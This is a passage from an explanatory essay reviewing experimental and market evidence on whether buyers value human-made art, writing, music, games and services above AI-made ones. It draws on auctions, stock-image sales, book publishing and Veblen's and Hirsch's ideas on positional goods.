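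In three of the experiments, people also thought more highly of a human-labelled painting after seeing an AI-labelled one than after seeing another human-labelled one. Horton told Columbia Business School that artists at a fair should remind visitors how much of the art on Etsy, an online marketplace, comes from algorithms. Artists who use AI can benefit from the same contrast. When judging a painting supposedly made by an artist and an AI program together, participants credited the artist with 54% of the work if they had just seen a painting by AI alone, and 37% if they had just seen one by a person.

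Estimated prices depend less on this comparison. The 62% gap came from people judging the first painting they saw, before they had anything to compare it with. Horton and colleagues suggest that separating human and AI work would soften the devaluation, but this may improve people's opinion of how AI pictures look more than it raises their estimates of what the pictures are worth.

People also rate prose lower when it is labelled as AI-written. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) found that human judges of literary style favoured text attributed to a person by 13.7 percentage points. Language-model judges favoured it by 34.3 points, and Haverals suggests that they absorbed the bias from human culture during training. A language model isn't trying to impress others or support an artist, so its ratings may reflect a convention about how to speak of AI work, and people's ratings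 may partly do the same. Such a convention could easily have no effect on what people spend.

### Auctions for prints and poems

Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024), in *Valuing AI Art*, registered a plan to auction small art prints to 240 students at Newcastle University. The students would bid secretly in groups of four over ten rounds, each for a different print. The highest bidder would win but pay only the second-highest bid, which makes it best for students to bid what a print is worth to them. A student who bid less could miss a print she would gladly have bought at the winner's price, and one who bid more could end up paying more than the print was worth to her. Only one randomly chosen round would count, so nobody would need to save money for a later print.

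The researchers also needed human and AI pictures that people could not tell apart. They planned to start with 100 of each and ask people online to estimate the chance that a person had made each one. They would keep only the images whose average estimate was statistically indistinguishable from 50%, then choose ten human and ten AI pictures that people valued about equally when they did not know the source. In the auction, some students would be told whether a person or AI had made each print, and others would not. Comparing the groups would show whether a human label raised bids, an AI label lowered them, or both.

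The registered plan contains the design and the predictions but no results. The three economists expected students to bid more for prints they knew to be human-made. The title of their 2025 working paper, *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*, contradicts that prediction. But with 60 students in each of the four conditions, and bids that varied as widely as theirs did, the experiment could easily have missed a premium of less than about £1.20, which would be a large percentage for a print worth a few pounds.

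The three then planned a bigger study with Timo Heinrich of Hamburg University of Technology, *Valuing AI Art* (2026). It called for 1,068 people in the United Kingdom, each with £12 to bid under the same auction rules. Some would bid for prints and others for mugs printed with a haiku. The AI model Claude wrote some of the haikus, and the rest came from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. With about 250 people in each condition, the researchers could expect to detect a premium of about 60 pence. They again predicted lower bids for AI work, for both prints and mugs.

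Each bidder in the follow-up would see only one kind of work and know its source. If bids differed, the researchers could not tell whether people were raising their bids for human work or lowering them for AI work. Hamburg University of Technology announced a working paper by the four economists, *A Silver Lining?* (2026), in July 2026. The announcement gives no results, so it does not show whether bidders paid more for human-made pictures or poems.

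Both auctions test a narrow version of the premium for human-made work. The winner receives a machine-printed sheet or mug that no artist has touched. Much of the human work comes from archives and old books, so buying it does little for living artists. Bidders who want an artist's touch, or who worry about artists' incomes, therefore have little reason to bid more for human-made work. Even so, Mandel and Imas, who also took bids for physical prints, found that a small AI contribution lowered bids sharply.

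### The end of a story

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether readers would give up money or time to finish a story. They told 654 Americans about the author Jason Brown and gave them a story written by GPT-4 but presented as typical of Brown's work. Half the participants learned that ChatGPT was the author, and the rest went on thinking it was Brown. Midway through, the researchers stopped the story and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up to see the ending, and how many minutes, up to six, they would spend copying out text for it. A random draw then set an amount of money or time, and readers who had offered at least that much had to give it up and could read on.

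Readers who believed that AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower than other readers did, especially for authenticity, atmosphere and literary merit. But both groups offered about 18 cents on average, with a difference of 0.2 cents. They also offered nearly the same number of minutes and spent about as long reading. When Abel and Johnson asked afterwards, 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing, mostly because they found it more meaningful or cared about writers' livelihoods. Within this group, those who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who did not, but offered about the same amount.

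Ratings were only loosely connected with payment, so these readers did not necessarily contradict themselves. A reader whose rating was one standard deviation higher offered about 4.8 cents more, so the AI label's effect on ratings should have lowered offers by only about 1.3 cents. The experiment was too small to reliably detect a fall of less than about 3 cents. The results are therefore consistent with a small premium for human writing but rule out anything close to 62%, which would have meant a fall of about 11 cents.

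Abel and Johnson asked for offers after people had started reading, when the story itself already gave them a reason to continue. A label might matter more to someone choosing a book from a list. The participants also paid the researchers, not a writer, so those who cared about writers' livelihoods could not help by offering more.

### A minute of play

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran an experiment in which the money did reach the makers. People designed small computer games by instructing an AI coding agent, and an AI model designed others without human help. Buyers tried a game and then stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play it for at least a minute instead of a plain black-and-white version. A random price decided whether they paid. Across three studies, 1,025 people designed or valued more than 1,600 games.

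Buyers in the first study offered an average of 47 cents for games designed by AI and 37 cents for games designed by other participants. Games designed by 180 people in creative jobs, such as game developers and graphic designers, also received lower offers than the AI games. Telling buyers whether a person or AI had designed a game hardly changed the gap. Across all the studies, buyers offered 6.8 cents more for AI games if they didn't know the source and 6.0 cents more if they did. Buyers who were told the source remembered it correctly for 93% of the games, so they had noticed it.

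In one study, Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers that the human designer would receive whatever they offered, and told others that their offer would not affect the designer's pay. This made no detectable difference to offers either. Concern for the maker, which many of Abel and Johnson's readers gave as a reason, did not detectably raise offers even when the designer received the money.

The label in this experiment was weak, however. It described a game as the work of a stranger "who worked with an AI", and the stranger had sent the coding agent only three messages. Participants in Horton's experiments valued a painting by an artist and an AI together below one by an artist alone. Buyers may have seen both kinds of game as largely AI products, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about work that a person did from start to finish. The result is also consistent with a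 human label worth as much as 7 cents.

### Songs

Disclosing that music was made by AI has sometimes mattered, but *When Music is Made by AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026), which reports three studies with German-speaking participants, also found cases where it did not. A survey of 2,000 people in 2018 and 2021 found no clear rejection of AI-composed music. In a 2024 experiment with 425 people, learning that a piece of electronic dance music came from AI did not lower listeners' opinions of it.

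The largest experiment, also from 2024, had 1,248 regular listeners of pop or electronic dance music. Some heard human-made songs and others heard AI songs, but only some were told which. Listeners who were not told slightly preferred the AI songs and were willing to pay as much for them as for the human ones. Those who learned that AI had made a song were less keen to hear it again and would pay less for it. In a ProMarket article, Friedrichsen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the pop listeners. They do not say in the article whether listeners had to pay what they offered, so the payments may have been real or hypothetical.

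An AI label may take more away from pop because pop fans often follow a singer's life as well as the songs, while many dance tracks come from producers the audience would not recognise by sight. This is a guess, since the experiment compared listeners of two genres and did not vary how much they knew about the performer.

Other research on music is similarly mixed. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* reports a study by Sarah Wu and Kevin Holmes, who found that people engaged less with music they believed AI had composed, even when a person had composed it. Wu and Holmes suggest that these listeners no longer imagine a story unfolding as the composer makes choices. But *Liking Without Endorsing* reports three experiments in which people expected less of AI music before hearing it and gave less weight to authorship afterward. This may be why some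 AI songs have reached the charts although people say they dislike the idea of them.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | What people valued | Payment | Do buyers keep it? | Effect of knowing the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horton and colleagues | Paintings | Imagined | Yes, in the gallery story | AI label lowers value, by 62% in one experiment |
| Zhang and Gosline | Advertising texts | Imagined | They get the right to use it | Human label raises offers by about 20% |
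| Friedrichsen and colleagues | Songs | Unclear | No | AI label lowers offers, mainly among pop listeners |
| Abel and Johnson | End of a story | Real | No | None detected |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Computer games | Real | No | None detected |
| Mandel and Imas | Art prints | Real | Yes | AI involvement lowers bids |
| Lane and colleagues, first auction | Art prints | Real | Yes | "Indifference", according to the title |

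Whether people had to pay real money explains much of the pattern. The largest gap comes from a question about an imaginary gallery, while the two experiments that charged people for a story or a game found no gap distinguishable from zero. People answering a hypothetical question can express an opinion about AI without spending anything. When they have to pay, they also consider what else they could do with the money, and a mild preference for human work may disappear. Mandel and Imas's bidders are the main exception.

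Bids for prints fell while offers for stories and games did not, perhaps because print buyers keep the work. They have already enjoyed the picture's appearance for free by looking at it, so they are paying for the object, and its history is part of what makes it worth having. Someone who pays to finish a story or play another minute of a game is buying more of an experience they have already sampled, so they learn little from a label about whether they will enjoy the rest.

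It does not explain why Lane and colleagues' bidders seemed indifferent, because the winners of those auctions kept their prints too. Their experiment may have been too small to detect a modest premium, or old pictures from an image library may not have made bidders think of a living artist. Comparing human and AI work could also matter, as it did for Horton's participants, but Lane and colleagues showed each student prints from only one source. Comparison cannot be enough to create a premium, though, since Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers valued labelled human and AI games one after another and still did not offer more for the human ones.

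Timing is another possible reason. Horton and colleagues ran their first experiments before most people had seen a convincing AI picture, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann sold their games in the summer of 2026 to people who mostly used AI themselves. Familiarity with AI may have weakened the reaction to the label. Only repeating the same experiment in different years could separate the effect of familiarity from the differences between paintings and games.

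All the real payments were small. Participants in the story and game experiments could offer at most a dollar per item, and bidders in the larger print auction had £12. These experiments give better evidence about cheap, anonymous work than about commissions, because Ruth has far more reason to care who painted her mother than a player has to care who designed a one-minute game.

### A higher valuation is not a Veblen effect

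Even the studies that found a premium do not show that demand for human-made work rises with its price. Suppose five people would pay at most $2, $4, $6, $8 and $10 for an AI print, and each would pay up to $2 more for the same picture from a human artist.

| Price | Buyers of the AI print | Buyers of the human print |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | 4 | 5 |
| $6 | 3 | 4 |
| $8 | 2 | 3 |
| $10 | 1 | 2 |

The human-made print sells better than the other at every price, so it has a human-provenance premium. But sales of both prints fall as the price rises, as they do for ordinary goods. If the artist raises the price from $4 to $10, three of the five buyers leave.

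These experiments could not have detected demand that rises with price. A person who states the most they would pay is agreeing to buy at any lower price, so the measured number of buyers cannot increase as the price rises. Celia wants a portrait at $9,000 but not at $900, so no single maximum describes her preferences. In a sealed auction, where the price depends on a rival's secret bid and her guests never learn it, she might bid nothing and appear to have no interest in portraits.

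Abel and Johnson point out that their readers chose in private, whereas in ordinary life people might pay extra for human writing to show others what they value. An experiment with an audience could test this, but such a premium would still not be a Veblen effect, which requires the high price itself to attract buyers. A reader who wants her friends to know that she supports human writers can show it just as well with a cheap human-written book as with an expensive one.

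The gallery experiments came closest to testing whether a higher price makes more people want the human painting, because Horton and colleagues told participants what paintings there usually sold for. But they gave everyone in the experiment the same typical price, so the answers cannot show what effect a higher one would have had.

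## What have markets for art, writing and music shown so far?

In the experiments with real payments, people spent at most a few dollars on something they had not gone looking for. Buyers in ordinary markets spend their own money on work they want, but nobody assigns the labels at random, so it is harder to tell what caused a change in sales. The most useful case so far is a stock image website that began selling AI pictures alongside human-made ones at the same price.

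### Stock images

A stock image is a ready-made picture that a business, blogger or journalist pays to use. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies one of the largest stock image sites, which has almost half a billion images and videos. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, and the artist receives 33% of the net price of each one. If a plan costs $30 for ten images, the artist earns about $1 per use.

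In December 2022 the site announced that it would admit AI images, and it began doing so about six months later. Sellers had to label any image made wholly or partly with AI, and the site could suspend the accounts of those who lied. It banned AI images of real brands and AI images meant for news, mainly because of copyright concerns. Goldberg and Lam used the brand images as a comparison group. They collected 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists under 1,841 search keywords, 395 of them brand names such as Starbucks, and compared changes in sales and uploads under brand names with those under ordinary keywords such as "tennis ball". The comparison is valid only if sales and uploads in both groups would have followed similar trends without AI, as they roughly had before the announcement.

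| Change caused by admitting AI images | Working paper, 2025 | Revised estimate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New images, all | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists, all | +89% | +47% |
| Active artists not using AI | −22% | −29% |
| Sales, all | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

*The 2025 column converts the logarithms in Goldberg and Lam's paper into percentages. The 2026 column comes from the summary of a talk by Goldberg in Kellogg School of Management's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026).*

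The two sets of estimates agree on the direction of every effect but differ considerably in size, especially for total sales. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but not when or how often, and they assumed that each image that sold did so in its first month. When they spread sales over later months, the estimated rise in total sales shrank to about 13%, while the fall for images made without AI was about 34%. The loss to sellers who did not use AI is therefore much better established than the growth of the market.

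The site charged one price for everything, so the study cannot measure how much extra buyers would pay for a human photograph. It does limit how large that premium could be for most of these customers, who could see the labels and filter out the AI images at no charge. Many bought AI images anyway, presumably because one suited the article or brochure better. Buyers like Ruth must be rare among people looking for a photograph of something as ordinary as a tennis ball.

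Sales of human-made images fell partly because artists uploaded fewer of them. But the share of new images made without AI that sold also fell, by 5.6 percentage points from an average of about 33%, so those still being uploaded faced stiffer competition.

The fall in the number of artists who did not use AI includes people who took it up as well as people who left. The total number of sellers, all of them people or firms, rose. On the revised figures, sales of images made without AI fell by almost the same proportion as the number of artists making them, so the average artist who carried on without AI sold about as many images as before, compared with about 12% fewer on the 2025 figures. On both sets of figures, these sales fell mainly because there were fewer artists. Goldberg and Lam think that mostly the weaker artists left, and Goldberg told Stanford's business school that "the good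 ones stay and the bad ones leave" (Waikar, 2025, *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*).

Specialising gave some protection. Goldberg and Lam estimate that sales of images made without AI fell by about 23% under the smaller keywords and 38% under the larger ones, though they warn that niche markets are particularly at risk because AI images entered them fastest. The revised study found that AI images clustered in similar styles and subjects, while artists working without AI moved into niches. Depicting people helped less. The site requires a signed release from anyone recognisable, which is harder to supply for an AI face. Artists working without AI cut their uploads less under keywords related to people, but their sales there fell by about as much as elsewhere.

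Similarly, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) found in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* that illustrators on Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art, posted much less after a prominent image generator appeared if they did not rely on AI. Those who drew characters that AI users also favoured, such as Pokémon, cut back most. Illustrators who were more exposed to AI also began to avoid the tags that AI images used and to draw a wider range of characters. Comic artists were less affected, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the need to keep a style consistent from one picture to the next. If they are right, comic artists could lose this protection as image generators get better at keeping a style consistent. The study measured uploads rather than income, so it shows how artists responded but not what fans would pay.

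### Artists' jobs and pay

National statistics show less disruption. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025), a working paper from the Munich research network CESifo, compares more and less exposed artistic occupations in the United States from 2017 to 2024, measuring exposure by how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or help with. Through 2023 there was little sign that earnings fell in the more exposed occupations, and some estimates showed a small rise. The evidence on employment was mixed, with weaker growth in 2023 in some versions of the analysis.

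Working hours responded more clearly than pay. In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis suggests that artists may be trying out more versions and spending more time on coordination without earning more. If their hours rose but their earnings did not, their hourly pay fell, which a study of annual earnings would not show. Makridis also warns that pay may adjust later than staffing and contracts.

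Online freelancers fared worse. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2023), also from CESifo, found that freelancers in highly exposed occupations on a large platform lost both work and income after the release of ChatGPT, and that the pattern was similar after the release of image generators. A client can drop a freelancer between jobs, while an employer has to dismiss staff or wait for them to leave. Makridis's figures combine staff designers, actors and musicians with freelancers, so the average could hide a sharp loss in low-priced work. The ranking is also based on language models, which may understate the pressure that image generators put on illustrators.

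Neither study is recent enough to settle much. The findings on pay stop in 2023, and the tools have improved enormously since.

### AI works sold as unique

Stock images are hardly positional goods, because stock sites license the same file to any subscriber. At the other end of the art market, sellers offer one object to one buyer. Some people argue that only human work can be scarce in this way, because anyone can ask a machine for another picture. Two auctions provide a rough test of this claim.

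Christie's held its first sale devoted to AI art, *Augmented Intelligence*, online from 20 February to 5 March 2025. Almost 6,500 people signed an open letter asking the auction house to cancel it, because many of the works used models trained on copyrighted art without a licence. Christie's sold 28 of the 34 lots for a total of $728,784 (Brady, 2025, *Christie's AI art auction outpaces expectations, bringing in more than $728,000*).

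| Work | Estimate | Price with fees |
|---|---|---|
| Refik Anadol, *Machine Hallucinations – ISS Dreams – A* | $150,000–$200,000 | $277,200 |
| Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, *Embedding Study 1 & 2* | $70,000–$90,000 | $94,500 |
| Charles Csuri, *Bspline Men* | $55,000–$65,000 | $50,400 |
| Harold Cohen, *Untitled (i23-3758)* | $10,000–$15,000 | $11,340 |
| Alexander Reben, *Untitled Robot Painting* | from $100 | $8,190 |
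| Pindar Van Arman, *Emerging Faces* | $180,000–$250,000 | Unsold |

*Estimates exclude fees. Figures from Brady and HENI.*

The sale's $728,800 total beat one low estimate and missed another. Brady gives a low estimate of $600,000 for the whole sale, while HENI's *Refik Anadol Leads Christie's Online $728,800 'Augmented Intelligence' Auction* (2025) gives combined estimates of $806,100 to $2.87 million. The total includes the 26% buyer's fee, but the estimates do not. Without the fee, the bids came to about $578,400, which is below both low estimates. Eight works sold below their low estimates even with the fee added, and six did not sell. Anadol's piece brought in 38% of the total.

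The sale's result was middling. It sold 82% of its 34 lots, while Christie's as a whole sold 87% in the first half of 2025, according to Artdaily's *Christie's reports $4.5 billion first half as auction sales rise 71 percent* (2026). The difference is about two lots.

In November 2024, Sotheby's sold *A.I. God*, a portrait of the mathematician Alan Turing by Ai-Da, a humanoid robot that paints with robotic arms, for $1,084,800 with fees (Fortune, 2024). The portrait drew 27 bids and had an estimate of $120,000 to $180,000 (The Art Newspaper, 2024).

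AI work can therefore be scarce. Someone paid over a million dollars for a one-of-a-kind painting made by a machine. Anadol's work is a 16-minute video that a computer can copy perfectly, so it is scarce only because the artist and the auction house limit who can own it. Sellers have long done this with photographs and prints by numbering the copies. Mandel and Imas's bidders also paid more for an AI print when it was the only copy, though the increase was smaller than for a human-made one.

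It is less clear whether these buyers were paying for AI work or for the people behind it. Christie's answered its critics by stressing that the artists already had established careers, some with work in leading museums. Herndon and Dryhurst made their piece for the Whitney Biennial, a major exhibition of American art, using a model trained on altered pictures of Herndon. Cohen wrote the drawing program behind his picture. A collector who buys one of these works is buying something that a known person decided to make. The price of an Anadol animation is therefore poor evidence of what the same animation would sell for without his name. It does suggest that AI involvement need not lower a work's value when the artist is known for using AI, although AI involvement did lower bids for Mandel and Imas's prints.

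The story contributed more to the price of Ai-Da's portrait. Sotheby's presented it as the first by a humanoid robot artist to come to auction, a distinction no later picture can have. The sale's 17 lots made a total of $1,250,640, according to Antiques and the Arts Weekly, so the other 16 brought in only about $166,000. Artnet News' *The First Work by A.I. Robot to Sell at Auction* described the response to the other lots as lukewarm and called it unclear whether later works by Ai-Da would sell as well. The robot's makers, a team led by the Oxford gallery owner Aidan Meller, can have it paint as many more portraits as they like. A human painter can also flood the market, but only within a working lifetime, a limit the robot doesn't have.

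Names, editions and stories can therefore make AI work exclusive. Whether they make it positional is harder to say, because we can't tell from an auction price why the winner wanted the lot. Omar would bid less if ten similar portraits existed, but a technology enthusiast who wanted a piece of history might bid the same. Celia would be happy with either auction, since newspapers printed the price.

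### The top of the art market

The most expensive human-made art has sold very well in 2026. In November, Porterfield (2026) reported the sale of a Van Gogh for $190 million, about 175 times the price of Ai-Da's portrait, in *Van Gogh painting sells for record $190m at Sotheby's*. Sales at Christie's, Sotheby's and Phillips rose 70% in the first half of the year, to $6.8 billion, according to Brady (2026) in *Auction houses made significant recoveries in 2026, ArtTactic report finds*.

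Cheap AI pictures probably have little to do with the recovery in art sales. Anders Petterson, who runs the research firm ArtTactic, attributes it to rising share prices, which made rich buyers richer, and to collectors starting to sell works they had held back during the slump. The slump ran from 2023 to the first half of 2025, while AI images were spreading. If abundant AI output had driven collectors towards human originals, sales should have risen in those years.

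*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) predicts that AI will take over the cheap end of creative markets and leave human makers a small, expensive niche, with little in between. The prediction comes from a simulation, so it needs checking against sales. An essay for Art Basel, which runs art fairs, raises a similar fear that value will collect among a few technology companies and "globally recognized blue-chip artists". The auction figures do not show the middle of the market shrinking. Petterson reports strong growth for works between $50,000 and $500,000, and online-only sales rose 22% from a five-year low.

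But a $50,000 picture is mid-market only by auction-house standards. Most auction lots are resales, so the money goes largely to previous owners, and many of the artists are dead. An illustrator who charges $300 for a book cover can't supply the kind of work that sets record prices, and is in a position much closer to that of stock image sellers. At that level, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 points to fewer sales for those who don't use AI.

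### Books

Novels almost never sell for more because a person wrote them. A paperback costs about the same whoever the author is, so a preference for human writing would show up in copies sold or in what publishers agree to print. In the clearest case so far, a publisher cancelled a book.

Hachette picked up Mia Ballard's self-published horror novel *Shy Girl*, released it in Britain in November 2025 and planned an American edition for April 2026. Readers complained for months that the prose seemed AI-written and the story lacked depth. Hachette withdrew the book shortly after the *New York Times* approached it with evidence of AI use, according to Publishers Weekly (2026), and cited its commitment to "original creative expression and storytelling". Ballard denied using AI and said that a friend who edited the book had done so without her knowledge. *Shy Girl* appears to be the first commercial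 novel that a major publisher has pulled over evidence of AI use, according to a *Times* article quoted in The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books*.

The book researcher Rachel Noorda told Publishers Weekly that such decisions tend to reflect "a market position rather than purely an ethical principle". That seems likely, since Hachette acted only after readers and reporters had objected. But its commercial motive need not have been that readers would pay more for human writing. American copyright law requires a human author, and the University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) suggests that Hachette may have worried that it could not protect the book from copying. Hachette may also have feared for its reputation with other authors.

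It is also unclear what readers wanted. The British edition had sold 1,800 print copies, according to The Nightly's *Buzzy Horror novel Shy Girl cancelled for AI use*, but most buyers had no reason to doubt that a person wrote the book. Many of the objections began with weak prose. A reader who dislikes a dull book and then suspects AI is judging the writing first, whereas Ruth would want the painter's work even if the print were just as good. Sales after the accusations would have been better evidence, but Hachette stopped selling the book.

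Established authors may have lost little so far. Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026) reports that Microsoft told a New York court in November 2026 that print sales of 125 books in a copyright case had declined more slowly after ChatGPT and Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, appeared than before. Microsoft is the defendant, so it had a strong reason to pick a flattering measure. The books also date from before 2017. Sales of most books drop quickly after publication and then level off, so the slower decline may just reflect their age. People who look for a novel by title already know whose book they want, so their purchases are a poor guide to a new author's prospects.

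### Recorded and live music

People who stream music can't easily pay more for a human song either. A subscriber pays the same fee each month whatever they play, and most services divide the money by share of plays. As with stock images, a listener's preference can change who gets the money but not how much they pay. Suppose a service has $1 million to pay out for 100 million plays, or a cent each. If AI songs take 20 million of those plays, human musicians receive $800,000 instead of $1 million, even if no listener values human music any less.

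Concerts let people spend more on a performer, and musicians have turned to them before. In *Post-ChatGPT* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Makridis writes that compressed music files and downloads sharply reduced CD sales, and that artists eventually adapted through live performance and streaming. Concerts stay scarce even when files are free to copy, because a hall has a fixed number of seats and a singer can be in only one place each night.

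The price gap between a $90 concert ticket and an almost free stream is a poor measure of the premium for human presence, because the ticket holder also gets loud sound, a crowd and a night out, and seats would be scarce even if a machine were playing. Musicians were turning to live shows long before AI could generate a convincing song, so growth in ticket income since 2022 would be weak evidence of an effect from AI unless it was faster for the performers whose recordings face the most AI competition. A promoter could measure the premium more directly by selling the same programme in the same hall, with a live band on some nights and an AI recording on others.

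The shift to live work also helps some musicians far more than others. A singer with fans can tour, but somebody who writes background music for shops and advertisements has no audience that would buy a ticket, and their customers resemble buyers of stock images.

### Advertising "no AI"

Sellers have begun to advertise work as human-made. The Society of Authors, the largest writers' trade union in Britain, has launched a logo for "human authored" books. Such labels show that sellers expect some buyers to care, or that makers want recognition, but they are not evidence that anybody has paid more. Printing a logo costs very little, so an author could reasonably use one in case it helps. Public sales figures for books that carry it are hard to find. Subscriptions to newsletters whose writers promise to use no AI are also weak evidence, because subscribers may be paying for the writer's knowledge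 or opinions.

A rise in sales after a firm adds a "no AI" label would not be enough to show that total demand for human-made work had grown. Suppose a company sells 1,000 birthday cards a month, prints "no AI" on them, and then sells 1,100. The 100 extra sales may have come from a rival that sells human-made cards without saying so. Those customers would go back if the rival added the same label, and card designers as a group would earn no more than before.

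To find out what the label is worth, the company would have to vary the price as well. It could sell labelled cards at $5 in randomly chosen shops and unlabelled ones at several lower prices in others. If the unlabelled card sold 1,100 copies only when the price fell to $4.50, the label would be worth about 50 cents a card to the customers who were deciding whether to buy. The company can't learn this from an advertising campaign, because the message changes everywhere at once, usually along with the design, the budget and the season.

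Firms also differ in what they exclude. Hachette permits AI for work it calls "operational", such as short marketing texts, but admits that the line between this and "creative" work can be difficult to draw. Only 22% of visual arts businesses in Britain have adopted generative AI, against 51% of creative businesses overall, according to a government-published report cited by Art Basel. Most of a gallery's competitors therefore don't use AI either, and it would struggle to charge extra for avoiding it while visitors still expect human work.

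## Are services performed by people becoming a luxury?

Someone who hires a tutor or a butler pays for a person's time and, unlike someone who buys a portrait, gets no object to display. Veblen nevertheless thought that rich households kept servants mainly to show their wealth, and that labour-saving machines had left these households with hardly any other reason to.

### Servants as a display of wealth

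In Veblen's account, keeping a staff that produces nothing displays more wealth than employing workers who grow crops, because the crops cover part of the workers' upkeep. Wealthy households therefore employed servants whose only job was to wait on one person, and those closest to the master had fewer and fewer duties until their service was almost nominal. Veblen called this "vicarious leisure", because the servants' unproductive time raised their employer's status.

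Veblen counted service that made the household healthier or more comfortable as productive and treated the rest as leisure, though it was often tiring work. He thought that households preferred strong young men as footmen because such men cost more and could have been doing heavy work. Training mattered for a similar reason. If a butler served dinner as clumsily as a ploughman, guests might suspect that his employer couldn't afford someone with years of training. Veblen concluded that servants were chiefly useful for "the evidence they afford of the master's ability to pay".

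Veblen argued that by 1899 households had so many mechanical aids that almost nobody would keep a domestic servant except to look respectable. Families said they needed help because they had too many social duties and too much housework. Veblen replied that their social calls and clubs were conspicuous leisure, and that the house was hard to run because they had filled it with things bought for show. He also thought most employers disliked having servants around and put up with them for the sake of appearances.

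On this reasoning, anyone who still wants a human waiter once a machine can bring the food is paying for display, but only if the machine replaces everything the waiter did, including the conversation. Veblen made an exception for people who looked after the sick, whom he considered nurses rather than domestic servants. That exception now covers many jobs. Imas lists teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and clergy among those whose attention or warmth is part of what people pay for, but gives no figures for any of them.

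Veblen remarked that people dislike having servants around. If people find a stranger's presence awkward, they would be better off with a machine when nobody is watching. Granulo and colleagues found something similar with tattoos. People cared less about having a human do the work when they were getting a tattoo removed than when they were getting one.

### Why everyone cannot have a butler

Few people can have servants unless they earn much more than the servants do. The British economist Roy Harrod based an argument about the limits of economic growth on this in a 1958 essay, which Hirsch later took up. Harrod used "democratic wealth" for the things that growth can eventually bring to everyone and "oligarchic wealth" for those that only a minority can ever have. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) lists old masterpieces, a home in the best part of New York, and mansions that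 need a large staff among his examples of oligarchic wealth.

Suppose everybody works 1,800 hours a year for the same hourly wage. Someone who spent their whole income on other people's time could buy 1,800 hours, or one person's working year. If productivity doubles, their wage doubles, but so does the price of an hour of service, so they can still buy only 1,800 hours. A country can make two cars for every adult, but it can't give every adult two full-time servants, because it would need twice as many servants as adults. In practice wages differ, and a lawyer can buy five hours of cleaning with one hour of work only because the cleaner earns a fifth as much.

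Most people are far from this limit. If every worker bought an hour of one-to-one service a day, providing it would take about a fifth of all working time. AI could make this easier by freeing people from other work. Most people could therefore have much more human attention than they do now, but a household with its own cook, driver and nanny would still depend on other households having none.

The limit also depends on how many customers one worker can serve at once. The staffing levels in this table are invented.

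| Service | Worker's time used per customer in an hour |
|---|---|
| Butler or private tutor | 60 minutes |
| Nurse looking after six patients | 10 minutes |
| Waiter serving 12 diners | 5 minutes |
| Teacher with a class of 25 | 2.4 minutes |
| Twenty musicians playing to 2,000 people | 0.6 minutes |

On these figures, a country could provide a hundred times as many hours of live music as private tuition with the same amount of work. Tickets for a particular singer would still be scarce, because fans want that singer and not just any performer.

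Hirsch included many personal services in the positional economy, but he put a service in the material economy, where supply can keep growing, if firms could mechanise it without making it worse "as it appears to the consumer". Whether AI makes tutoring plentiful therefore depends partly on what pupils and parents think of AI tutors. If they find an AI tutor as good as a person, the shortage of human tutors hardly matters. If they don't, more families will compete for the same human tutors as incomes rise.

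Tyssedal describes three ways Hirsch thought people compete for something scarce. They may crowd in until its quality falls, as when a school adds pupils to every class. The price may rise until only the richest can pay. Sellers may also demand more from applicants, as when a sought-after music teacher starts to hold auditions. Hirsch described this competition as zero-sum, meaning that one person can gain only if another loses. Tyssedal adds that this is only roughly right when supply can grow a little. For example, more people can train as therapists, although it takes years.

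Many of these services are scarce but not positional in Frank's sense. Patients compete over the price and a nurse's time, but not over who has the better nurse.

### More baristas at Starbucks

Starbucks is the best-known company to have moved back towards using people. Imas treats it as a test case because coffee is easy to make by machine and the equipment has existed for years. If firms always replaced workers when they could, baristas should have been among the first replaced.

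For a few years Starbucks tried to make up for having fewer staff by installing equipment, including its Siren System for preparing drinks. In April 2025 its chief executive, Brian Niccol, stopped the wide rollout of that system and promised to spend more on staff. CBS News quotes him as saying the equipment "doesn't solve the customer experience that we need to provide". The company hoped ceramic mugs and handwritten notes on cups would persuade customers to come back and stay longer. Other large restaurant chains were announcing big investments in technology at the time, according to Allwork.Space's *Starbucks Bucks Automation Trend, Commits To Increasing Store Staffing* (2025).

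Sales later recovered. Fast Casual's *Starbucks closes fiscal 2026 with 7.9% North America comp gain* (2026) reports that Starbucks's comparable sales, which exclude the effect of new cafés, rose 7.2% worldwide in the final quarter of its 2026 financial year. Customers made more purchases and spent more on each.

This growth is hard to attribute to the extra baristas because Starbucks made many other changes. It introduced the new staffing together with an algorithm for handling orders, according to Restaurant Dive. It also cut its menu by 30% and gave baristas an AI assistant that helps them fix equipment, learn recipes and decide which orders to make first (Fortune, 2026). Its plans for 2027 include AI that helps baristas take drive-through orders (Cansler, 2026, *4 operations moves behind Starbucks' 2027 growth plan*). Imas's claim that Starbucks is rolling back automation is true of the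 Siren System but not of the company as a whole.

Many customers may also have come back because the queue was shorter, in which case a faster machine would have pleased them just as much. Staffing was still a problem in November 2025, when more than 1,000 unionised baristas went on strike. They wanted Starbucks to hire more people to shorten waits, and to give existing staff enough hours to qualify for benefits.

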